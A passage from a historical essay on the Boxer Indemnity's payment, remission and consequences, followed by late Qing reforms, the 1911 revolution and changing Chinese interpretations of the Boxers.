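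The returned money paid for Chinese students to attend American universities. China agreed to send about a hundred a year for the first four years and at least fifty a year after that. At first it could not find enough qualified candidates, and only 47 of about 630 people passed the first examination in 1909. In 1911 the government opened a preparatory school in a former imperial garden outside Beijing. The school later became Tsinghua University, now one of China's leading universities. About 1,300 students went to the United States under the programme by 1937, including the philosopher Hu Shi and Qian Xuesen, who later led China's missile programme.

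### Was it generosity?

American officials presented the remission as a gift. *Remission of the Chinese Indemnity*, a note in a law journal, quotes a statement that the United States had acted voluntarily "as proof of sincere friendship for China". For decades most historians in the United States accepted this account and added that a grateful China had freely chosen to spend the money on education.

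Hunt (1972), in *The American Remission of the Boxer Indemnity*, used Chinese as well as American diplomatic records to challenge both parts of this story. He argues that John Hay deliberately asked for twice what Americans had lost, even though his own diplomats protested that 25 million dollars was too much. Liang Cheng, China's minister in Washington, then spent three years persuading a reluctant Roosevelt administration to return the surplus.

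Hunt also found that the Chinese government had wanted to spend the money on projects with quicker benefits. Rockhill feared that officials would waste it and campaigned for it to be spent on education. In 1908 Yuan Shikai and Governor-General Xu Shichang of Manchuria sent Tang Shaoyi to Washington to propose using the funds in Manchuria, where they wanted a development bank. They hoped American money would help China hold the region against Japan and Russia. The Roosevelt administration had already settled on the education plan and did not want trouble with Japan, so it refused.

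Hunt's evidence is strong on the terms of the remission but weaker on Hay's motives, which Hunt acknowledges he had to infer from Hay's instructions to his negotiators. Hay may have expected the powers to scale down all their claims together and so asked for more than he needed. As early as 1901, he also seems to have wanted to return any surplus. In February 1905, the Auckland Star's *Returning Boxer Indemnity* (1905) reported that he had decided to do so, although it gave the sum as £4.4 million, about twice what the United States eventually cut from the bond.

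The decision was somewhat generous, since the United States had no legal duty to return anything and for years no other power did. But the money was an overcharge, and supporters of the education plan also expected it to benefit their own country. In 1906 Edmund James, president of the University of Illinois, told Roosevelt that the nation that educated China's young people would gain the most influence and trade there. Many Chinese students were then going to Japan. The scholarships probably did China more lasting good than a bank in Manchuria would have, since Japan seized the region in 1931, though nobody in 1908 could have known that would happen.

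### The rewards of war and revolution

By 1917 China was a republic. Its premier, Duan Qirui, wanted to join the First World War on the side of the Allies, but President Li Yuanhong and much of the public did not. George Morrison, the former Times correspondent who now advised the Chinese government, told Duan that the war was a "heaven sent opportunity". Duan won, and China declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary in August.

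The Allies offered their reward on 8 September. According to Chang and Kao, China could postpone its indemnity payments for five years, permanently stop paying Germany and Austria-Hungary, and revise its import duties. The cancellation was the most valuable concession, because the two enemy countries had held almost 21 per cent of the indemnity and China would have paid them about 138 million taels after 1917 on the original schedule.

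The postponement only moved the last instalment from 1940 to 1945. The British government still regarded the money as its own. In Hansard's *Boxer Indemnity*, a member of Parliament asked for an assurance that it would not be "squandered upon educating Chinese students in England", and a minister replied that Britain's share was due to the Exchequer for the benefit of the taxpayer.

After the revolution of 1917, the Soviet government renounced Russia's share, the largest, along with other tsarist privileges in China. It first announced the policy in 1919, when it was fighting a civil war and had few allies abroad. China continued to pay some money to the old regime's diplomats until 1920. A treaty between the Soviet government and China confirmed the renunciation in May 1924 and set the Russian share aside for education, but only after China had met other obligations secured on it. Chinese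 governments had already pledged much of this money to holders of their domestic bonds, which delayed the funding for schools.

### The gold franc dispute

When payments resumed in December 1922, the Russian share no longer went abroad and Germany's had been cancelled. France, Belgium, Italy and Spain, which together held almost a quarter of the indemnity, had chosen to receive francs. France had printed a great deal of money during the war, and by 1923 a paper franc was worth only about a third of its pre-war value in gold. China owed France about 14.5 million francs a year, which would be worth around £570,000 if paid in gold francs and about a third of that if paid in paper francs.

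China offered to pay in paper francs. The four countries replied that the Protocol had made the indemnity a gold debt, and the other powers supported them. Koo answered on 26 December 1923 in the note that Bell forwarded. He agreed that China owed gold, but said that "gold" meant the creditors' gold-standard currencies, not the metal itself. The Protocol had fixed the tael's value in francs, marks and pounds rather than in a weight of gold. In 1905 the creditors had chosen telegraphic transfers, and a transfer delivered whatever money was current in the receiving country at the time. Koo argued that China had accepted its losses when exchange rates went against it, so its creditors should do the same. He added that nobody could say how far a currency had to fall before the rule changed.

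This was a better case than China had made in 1902, when the powers insisted that it pay at the market rate on the day. Now four of them wanted to escape that rate. The main weakness in Koo's argument was his reference to currencies issued on the basis of a gold standard, because nobody could still exchange paper francs for gold at a fixed rate. Chang and Kao claim that Koo accepted all the French terms in this note, but he accepted only the word "gold" and rejected the French meaning of it.

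Ronald Macleay, the British minister in Beijing, complained of "specious reasoning" in the note but also called China's case plausible and thought it should go to arbitration. Francis Aglen, Hart's successor at the Customs, thought China was wrong. Hart had never held the customs revenue, but after the 1911 revolution foreign commissioners took charge of it and deposited it in foreign banks so that the creditors would be paid. Aglen could therefore hold back the French share, calculated at the full gold rate, so that China could not spend it while the dispute continued.

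France put further pressure on China by refusing to ratify a treaty on Chinese import duties until China paid in gold. Nine countries had agreed to the treaty at a conference in Washington in February 1922. It let China add a surtax of 2.5 per cent to its import duties, to be arranged at another conference in China, but it could not take effect until all nine countries ratified it. France also held up surplus salt revenue deposited in a French bank. It considered an embargo on the customs revenue, but Britain objected because this would have hurt the other creditors.

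Duan Qirui, who returned to power in late 1924, gave in in April 1925. China would keep paying the remaining instalments, but in American dollars, which were worth their full value in gold, and France would release the money for agreed uses. Much of it would repay people in Asia who had lost deposits in the Banque Industrielle de Chine, a failed Franco-Chinese bank, and some would go to education. Italy and Belgium made similar agreements that autumn.

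Duan's settlement gave China some say over how the money was spent and released funds that Aglen had been withholding. Chinese critics had little patience for the details and pointed out that China was still paying in a gold currency, as France had wanted. After police under British command shot into a crowd of protesters in Shanghai's International Settlement on 30 May 1925, almost any agreement with foreigners looked like a betrayal.

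Refusing to settle could also be expensive. Chang and Kao describe a separate dispute over loans that Austrian lenders had made to China before the war, which Italy took up when some of the lenders became Italian. In November 1922 Luo Wengan, the finance minister, agreed to replace the old loans with a new one of about £5.8 million. His political enemies had him arrested on corruption charges. The courts cleared him, but the government cancelled his agreement, and later ministers were afraid to reopen it. When Duan settled in September 1925, the new loan was almost £6.9 million.

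### How the other creditors returned their shares

In July 1922 a British minister told Parliament that he knew of no country other than the United States that had remitted any of the indemnity (Hansard, 1922). Within a few years almost all the main creditors had adopted schemes to return their shares, though each kept some control over how China used the money.

The United States gave up its remaining instalments under a resolution of May 1924. China was then divided among rival armies. The Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to President Coolidge* records that the Chinese government wanted a board of Chinese and American citizens to manage the money. The board became the China Foundation, which supported science, schools and libraries.

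Britain announced in December 1922 that it would spend the indemnity China still owed it, about £11.2 million, on purposes that benefited both countries. The instalments went into a special account at the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank while the British argued for years about how to use them. In 1930 Britain and the new Nationalist government agreed to put most of the money into railways and other public works, which would pay interest to an education fund. China would buy much of the equipment in Britain, so part of the money returned to China went to British manufacturers.

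Japan kept the tightest control over how its share was spent. A file catalogued as the Foreign Office's *China* (1923) already mentions a Japanese Bureau of Cultural Undertakings in China, which used the money to support Chinese students in Japan and research institutes. Officials in Tokyo ran the scheme, and many Chinese educators distrusted it as a way of extending Japanese influence.

These schemes benefited China more than sending the money abroad would have, but they did not restore its control over the revenue. Chinese taxpayers also continued to pay the same tax, since a remission changed only where the money went.

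### How much did China pay?

China paid about 669 million taels, according to a commonly quoted count. Some accounts state that it paid the full 982 million, but that was the amount on the original schedule. The count can be roughly checked against the schedule and the creditors' shares.

| Payment | Million taels, at the Protocol rate |
|---|---|
| Interest for the second half of 1901 | 9 |
| Instalments from 1902 to 1916 | 297 |
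| January to November 1917, without enemy shares after March | 19 |
| Settlement of the exchange dispute, 1905 | 8 |
| December 1922 to the end of 1938, without the German and Austro-Hungarian shares | 327 |
| Total | 660 |

The total is within about 1.5 per cent of the usual count. It includes Russia's share after 1922, which the Customs kept setting aside even though the money stayed in China. Without that share, the total would be about 540 million. British figures support the calculation up to 1922. When the suspension ended, China still owed Britain 67.5 per cent of the original principal and interest, which matches the schedule if China paid on time until November 1917 and paid nothing after that.

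The figure of 669 million taels does not measure how much silver China spent, because the tael's market value changed so much. It also combines money the powers kept with money they returned. From the end of 1922, nearly all the payments went into some form of remission or stayed in China. The creditors therefore kept roughly 330 million taels outright, almost all of which they had received by the end of 1917. This was about a third of the originally scheduled total, but nearly four times Hart's estimate of the Qing government's yearly revenue.

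China stopped paying the indemnity around the end of 1938, when Japan had occupied most of the ports whose customs revenue secured the debt. Chang and Kao write that China discharged the indemnity that year, but the postponed schedule ran until 1945 and China had not paid off the debt.

### Did prompt payment win back the tariff?

In an edict of early 1901, the court said it would measure China's resources and use them to win the goodwill of foreign countries. Chinese critics have quoted this ever since as proof that Cixi would give away anything to keep her throne. Chang and Kao defend the policy, which they call a "diplomacy of appeasement". They argue that by paying its debts reliably, China kept peaceful relations with the powers for a quarter of a century and earned favours in return, such as Tsinghua, the concessions of 1917 and the conference on China's tariff that opened in October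 1925.

The first two examples are weak. The American remission came three years after the exchange settlement, but Hunt's evidence suggests that it resulted from Liang Cheng's campaign and an inflated American claim, and the Auckland Star reported Hay's decision months before the settlement. The Allies made their concessions in 1917 because China had joined the war. Prompt payment also did not protect China from its creditors. China was paying Japan's share of the indemnity in 1915 when Japan presented the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan sweeping control over the Chinese government.

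The argument about the tariff is stronger. France, Italy and Belgium had blocked the tariff conference but supported it once Duan settled with them. Wang Shu-huai thinks Duan gave in when China had a legal case worth fighting. Chang and Kao reply that the conference was worth far more than the money China lost on the franc, and that Aglen was already withholding the French share at the gold rate. They are probably right about the relative sums, since a higher tariff would bring in money every year from all of China's imports.

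But the conference did not produce a treaty. Civil war broke out around Beijing, Duan fell in April 1926, and the foreign delegates had no government to negotiate with. In November 1925 they had agreed to recognise China's right to set its own tariff from January 1929. This is the best evidence for Chang and Kao's view, because the Nationalist government introduced its new tariff at that time. But by then the Nationalists had defeated or won over most of the northern generals and had mass protests and boycotts behind them. The United States recognised China's tariff autonomy in July 1928 and other powers followed, though Japan held out until 1930. Paying the indemnity seems to have removed an obstacle, but the Nationalists' strength probably did more to make the powers give way.

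Frank King takes a darker view of the whole debt. His study, *The Boxer Indemnity*, is subtitled "Nothing but Bad", and he points out the indemnity's contradictory effects from the start. While China was negotiating over how much it owed, for example, Hart had to arrange a bank loan of 10,000 taels a month for Prince Qing, its chief negotiator. King's subtitle is too sweeping if it covers the universities that the indemnity later supported. But his emphasis usefully corrects Chang and Kao, who count the favours China received without giving enough weight to what it had paid for them.

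The critics who describe the payments as submission also tend to assume that China could have refused to pay. China might have won better terms on the franc through arbitration, but an outright default would have been much riskier, especially after 1911, because foreign banks held the customs revenue and weak governments in Beijing depended on the surplus that Aglen released to them. The historian C. Martin Wilbur thought Duan's decision "inescapable" for this reason.

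In 1930 the Nationalist government began charging import duties in a gold unit of account, so that its income would keep up with its foreign debts when silver fell. China had asked the powers for this in 1903. The change came just in time, because by 1931 the tael was worth about half the Protocol rate.

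## Reform, revolution and later judgements of the Boxers

The Qing court announced sweeping reforms while foreign troops still held Beijing. In early December 1900 it asked senior officials for proposals on government, the army, schools and finance, according to Ichiko's *Political and institutional reform 1901–11* (2008). On 29 January 1901 Cixi issued a reform edict from Xi'an in the emperor's name. She argued that Chinese students of the West had learned its languages and machinery but ignored its institutions, and that China had therefore gained neither wealth nor power, according to the summary in Rhoads's *Manchus and Han* (2000).

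Cixi had crushed a similar programme in 1898, so the edict awkwardly dismissed Kang Youwei's measures of that year as "mutinous laws" and not true reforms. In 1904 she pardoned most of the people she had punished in 1898, but not Kang, his colleague Liang Qichao or the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen.

### Schools, soldiers and assemblies

A new Office of Governmental Affairs collected the proposals. The most influential came from Liu Kunyi and Zhang Zhidong, the Yangzi governors. Over the next few years the court set up ministries of commerce, police and education, sent students abroad and ordered the provinces to open modern schools.

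The schools grew slowly at first because ambitious families still prepared their sons for the civil service examinations, which tested the Confucian classics. Yuan Shikai, Zhang and other governors argued that the schools would never succeed while the examinations offered a surer route to office. The court abolished the examinations in September 1905, and by 1909 the modern schools had more than a million pupils. But the examinations had given educated men across China a common training and a reason to stay loyal to the throne, and the court had no comparable replacement.

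The army changed just as much. In 1905 the court planned a national force of 36 divisions, each with about 12,500 men including support staff. The planned cost was roughly 50 million taels a year, more than two and a half times the annual indemnity payment. By 1911 China had trained only about 190,000 of these soldiers, but at the planned rates they would still have cost some 20 million taels a year, about as much as the indemnity. Taxpayers therefore had to fund expensive reforms as well as the indemnity.

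The court turned to political reform last, promising in 1906 to prepare a constitution and setting a nine-year timetable in 1908. Voters in 21 of the 22 provinces elected assemblies in 1909. Only a small number of wealthy or educated men could vote, and many of them did not, while some sold their votes. The assemblies could debate provincial business but not control the governors. A National Assembly, with half its members chosen by the court, met in Beijing in 1910.

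### Did the defeat cause the reforms?

Many of the early measures revived reforms from 1898. Fordham University's list of that year's edicts includes school boards in every city, naval academies, and bureaus for commerce, mines and railways. The emperor had also tried to remove the most rigid essay from the examinations, which the court did in 1901. These ideas therefore predated the defeat, and the powers did not impose them. The main administrative reform the powers demanded was the new foreign ministry.

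The defeat mattered more because it removed the people who had blocked reform. Prince Duan was in exile, and Gangyi and Yuxian were dead. Chiculture points out that the southern governors, whose standing had risen, favoured reform. Cixi also had to show foreign governments and her own officials that she could still rule. Nothing she did in 1899 suggests that she would have returned to reform without a war, though she might have done so eventually.

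The events of 1900 had less influence on the later measures. The court took up constitutional government after Japan, which had a constitution, defeated Russia, which did not. It also went well beyond the emperor's attempted reforms of 1898 by abolishing the examinations and creating elected assemblies, neither of which he had done. Rhoads cites the historian Douglas Reynolds, who thinks the reforms amounted to a revolution in themselves and perhaps achieved more than the 1911 revolution.

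Cixi did much less to change Manchu privileges. Most Manchus belonged to the Eight Banners, a hereditary military caste that received state stipends and could not legally take most other work. In 1901 Zhang and Liu proposed letting them become civilians and spending the savings on schools. Cixi lifted the ban on marriage between Manchus and Han, the Chinese majority, in 1902, but she did not act on the main proposal until 1907, when she issued a decree that officials never carried out.

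### The Mackay treaty

The Protocol committed China to talks on new commercial treaties. Sheng Xuanhuai and Lü Haihuan spent most of 1902 negotiating with a British delegation under James Mackay, and the two sides signed a treaty on 5 September. The powers had demanded these talks for the benefit of their merchants, but Zhang Zhidong used them to raise extraterritoriality. In Article XII, Britain said it would be "prepared to relinquish her extra-territorial rights" once it was satisfied with China's laws and courts. The United States and Japan made similar promises in 1903.

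No Western power had made China such an offer before, and it gave legal reformers a strong argument at court. Officials under Shen Jiaben and Wu Tingfang, the former minister in Washington, began rewriting the criminal law. Chiculture notes that China abolished execution by slicing, among other changes. But Britain alone would decide when the reforms were good enough. In 1926 an international commission was still advising foreign governments to wait, and Britain kept its rights until 1943, when China was its wartime ally.

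The treaty's tariff clauses achieved even less. China would abolish likin and could then raise import duties to as much as 12.5 per cent. British merchants had complained about likin for decades, yet a meeting of their main lobby in Shanghai endorsed the treaty by only 53 votes to 45. The exchange required every other treaty power to accept the same terms, which did not happen. By 1905 the merchants were complaining that China was ignoring the treaty. Import duties stayed at 5 per cent, and China kept collecting likin until 1931.

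### The boycott of 1905

The boycott of American goods was a protest against the treatment of Chinese people in the United States, which had barred Chinese labourers since 1882. Immigration officers also humiliated merchants and students who had a legal right to enter. A treaty in which China had accepted the exclusion of labourers expired in December 1904, and China refused to renew it on the same terms.

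In May 1905 Shanghai merchants gave the United States two months to change its policy. When it did not, they stopped ordering American goods, and students spread the boycott to Canton and other cities through meetings, posters and newspapers. Boycotters asked people not to harm Americans, partly on principle and partly because they remembered what had followed the violence of 1900.

The boycott soon divided its supporters. Students wanted shopkeepers to stop selling American cloth and flour, while merchants with full warehouses wanted to sell their stock first. Yuan Shikai suppressed the campaign in Tianjin, and at the end of August the court, under American pressure, told governors to restrain it. The boycott faded in Shanghai by the end of the year but lasted into 1906 in Canton.

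President Theodore Roosevelt had ordered immigration officers in June to treat merchants, students and travellers politely. This helped those who could legally enter, but Congress kept the ban on labourers until 1943. The boycott may also have helped persuade Americans to return part of the indemnity, since educators and exporters wanted to repair relations with China.

Neither the treaty nor the boycott restored much control, but they did China far less harm than the Boxer war had. The boycott also gave townspeople a method they used again, against Japan in 1908 and Britain in 1925.

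### From the defeat to the revolution

On 10 October 1911, soldiers of the New Army mutinied at Wuchang, Zhang Zhidong's old provincial capital. According to Zheng's *The Politics of Rights and the 1911 Revolution in China*, fourteen provinces declared independence from the Qing that year. The last emperor, a child, abdicated on 12 February 1912.

Chiculture traces growing support for the revolution to the war of 1900, which turned people against both the invaders and the government. There is evidence that the court lost prestige. In December 1900 the British consul-general at Hankou reported that Zhang "hates the Manchus" for living off China and wanted to abolish all their privileges. Zhang had good reason to distance himself from the war party when speaking to a British official, but he repeated milder versions of the argument to Cixi. When Russia stayed in Manchuria in 1903, students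 in China and Japan held what Rhoads considers the first mass nationalist demonstrations. Revolutionaries used the court's weakness to argue that Manchus could not defend China.

Yet Zhang served the dynasty until he died in 1909, and Sun's own uprising in Guangdong in the autumn of 1900 failed within weeks. Anger at the defeat does not explain why the Qing fell eleven years later rather than in 1901, when foreign troops occupied its capital and had beaten its best armies.

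New taxes also explain less of the revolution than they seem to. Indemnity surcharges caused riots, but peasants protesting against taxes did not lead the revolution. The biggest protest of 1911 was about railways. In May the court nationalised the main lines and arranged foreign loans to pay for them, a policy that Sheng Xuanhuai, now a minister, had promoted. In Sichuan, a levy on rents had forced many landowners to buy shares in the provincial railway company, and they stood to lose much of their money. Their campaign drew in students, porters, monks and even some Manchus. One slogan called on people to protect the railway and break the loan agreement. The court sent troops from Hubei to deal with the protests in Sichuan, which left Wuchang less well defended.

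The provinces' declarations of independence in 1911 seem similar to the southern governors' refusal to fight in 1900, but the governors had claimed to be protecting the throne, while the leaders of 1911 were different people who rejected it. Zheng finds that New Army officers began the revolt in the first six provinces to rebel, and that members of provincial assemblies often took over the government or helped to run it. Both groups were products of the reforms.

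Rhoads calls 1911 a revolution of rising expectations, in which the dynasty fell because it was not reforming fast enough. Assembly members wanted a parliament and a cabinet responsible to it. In May 1911 the court instead appointed a cabinet of eight Manchus, one Mongol and four Han Chinese, which Schoppa thinks made the court look "totally politically inept". Several of the ministers were imperial princes.

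Besides general anger at the defeat, the Protocol had two more specific links to the dynasty's last years. The powers had insisted that an imperial prince head the new foreign ministry. Rhoads notes that no prince had headed a regular ministry before, and that this appointment set a precedent for the cabinet of 1911. Prince Qing, who headed the ministry, became prime minister in that cabinet. Prince Chun, who had gone to Berlin to apologise under the Protocol, became regent for his infant son in 1908 after Cixi and the Guangxu Emperor died. Apparently modelling himself on Wilhelm II, he took personal command of the armed forces and gave his brothers senior military posts. These choices offended the reformers, but the Protocol did not force him to make them.

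The war also probably left Yuan with fewer rivals. Allied and Russian troops shattered the Manchu forces around Beijing and in Manchuria, while Yuan kept his division safe in Shandong and later built the country's strongest army around it. The court took four of his six divisions from him and later dismissed him, but in October 1911 it had to call him back because many of the army's officers were still loyal to him. Yuan then negotiated the emperor's abdication and became president of the new republic.

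Zheng's survey of a century of scholarship covers explanations of the revolution based on revolutionaries, social classes, the growth of the state and new political ideas. The Boxer defeat is not among the main explanations. It seems to have contributed chiefly by starting the reforms, and the court's mistakes after 1908 mattered more.

### Superstition or patriotism?

Educated Chinese reformers mostly despised the Boxers at first. Liang Qichao thought they were ignorant and superstitious, and the philosopher Hu Shi condemned them as irrational and barbaric. These critics assumed that, whatever their motives, the Boxers had brought on the invasion and the indemnity, and that only modern learning could make China strong enough to avoid another defeat.

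Some foreign critics of empire judged the Boxers more kindly. Mark Twain called the Boxer "a patriot" and wished him success, but he was judging the cause and knew little about the killing of converts. Most Western accounts focused on the sieges and murdered missionaries. In the introduction to his collection with Tiedemann, Robert Bickers argues that British writers likened the events to the Indian Mutiny and the legations to Lucknow. This comparison let readers forget that China and the powers had fought a war.

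Chen Duxiu, a leading critic of traditional culture, changed his mind completely about the Boxers. In October 1918 he wrote about the Ketteler arch, describing a choice between a bright road of "republicanism, science, and atheism", in the University of Illinois Library's translation, and a dark one of autocracy and superstition. He asked which road the Chinese should take if they never wanted to see another Boxer movement or another such monument. His argument depended on superstition having led to national humiliation.

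In September 1924 Chen, by then leader of the Communist Party, published an article on two misconceptions about the Boxers. He now treated the uprising as a legitimate response to foreign aggression and directed his anger at Chinese who served foreigners. His politics had changed since 1918, and he cared less about the harm the uprising had done than about whether Chinese people would resist again. A year later, after the shootings in Shanghai, his fellow Communist Qu Qiubai linked the Boxers to the new protests and called the uprising a real movement of national liberation.

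The People's Republic adopted much of this view after 1949. Its textbooks described the Boxers as a patriotic, anti-imperialist peasant movement that failed because it had no modern working class to lead it. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, propagandists praised the Boxers as heroes and presented the Red Guards, Mao Zedong's young militants, as their successors. The official view also credits the Boxers with stopping the partition of China. Without this claim, its defenders can still praise the Boxers' courage, but they have much less to weigh against the indemnity and the foreign garrisons.

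Since the 1980s, Chinese scholars have paid more attention to village life, religion and the local economy, but the subject has remained political. On 1 October 2000, China's national day, the Vatican canonised 120 martyrs, 83 of whom had died in the Boxer violence. The Chinese government objected strongly to both the people chosen and the date.

### The dispute over Yuan Weishi

On 11 January 2006, *Freezing Point*, a supplement of the *China Youth Daily*, published the essay *Modernization and History Textbooks* by Yuan Weishi, a historian in Guangzhou. Yuan (2006) complained that schools were still teaching children to hate foreigners. The authorities closed the supplement within two weeks. It reappeared on 1 March with a long reply to Yuan, which admitted that the Boxers had "many flaws" but called them a "primitive model" of Chinese resistance to imperialism.

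Yuan was strongest on the order of events. One textbook mentioned the destruction of the railway only as a way of stopping Seymour's column. Yuan quoted a telegram showing that Boxers had torn up track southwest of Beijing by 28 May, nearly two weeks before Seymour set out. But he went too far when he concluded that the Boxers' destruction came before the foreign armies, because Germany had seized Jiaozhou in 1897, before the mass movement existed.

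Yuan was also careless with some of his numbers. He repeated a claim that Boxers had killed more than 100,000 people in Beijing, which is far above the usual estimate for Christian deaths in the whole country. He described the indemnity as six years of national income, although it was closer to five years of the central government's revenue.

Yuan argued mainly that the uprising had brought the indemnity, the Russian massacres and the loss of life in north China, and that rivalry among the powers, not the Boxers, had prevented partition. He thought China should have kept its treaties, however unfair, and used the peace to reform. The losses he listed were real, but peace had not produced reform in 1899. Yuan himself wrote that China took about 60 years to decide on reform, from the Opium War to the new policies of the early twentieth century. That decision came directly after the defeat.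 This timing weakens his claim that the uprising only held China back, though it does not justify the killing, which reforms such as opening schools did not require.

The official reply was harder to refute because it depended less on results. If the Boxers mattered as an early example of resistance, China's losses in 1901 could not count against them. For the same reason, the reply was little help in judging whether resisting in this way had been a good idea.

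Bickers writes that the Boxers "had, despite themselves, saved China", because the powers accepted after 1900 that the most aggressive phase of imperialism was over. One can accept this argument without admiring the Boxers, but it holds only if they caused the change, and the rush for leases had ended two years earlier. Chiculture is harsher, blaming the war for China's semi-colonial status and warlordism. It also exaggerates by saying that China totally lost control of its salt tax.

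Official references to 1900 now often leave out the Boxers. In March 2021, during a tense meeting between Chinese and American diplomats in Alaska, the *People's Daily* posted a photograph of the talks beside one of the Protocol being signed in 1901. The comparison worked for readers who saw the Protocol as China's weakest moment, whatever they thought of the uprising. Chinese and German scholars were likewise able to work together on the 2026 guide to looted objects without first agreeing about the Boxers.
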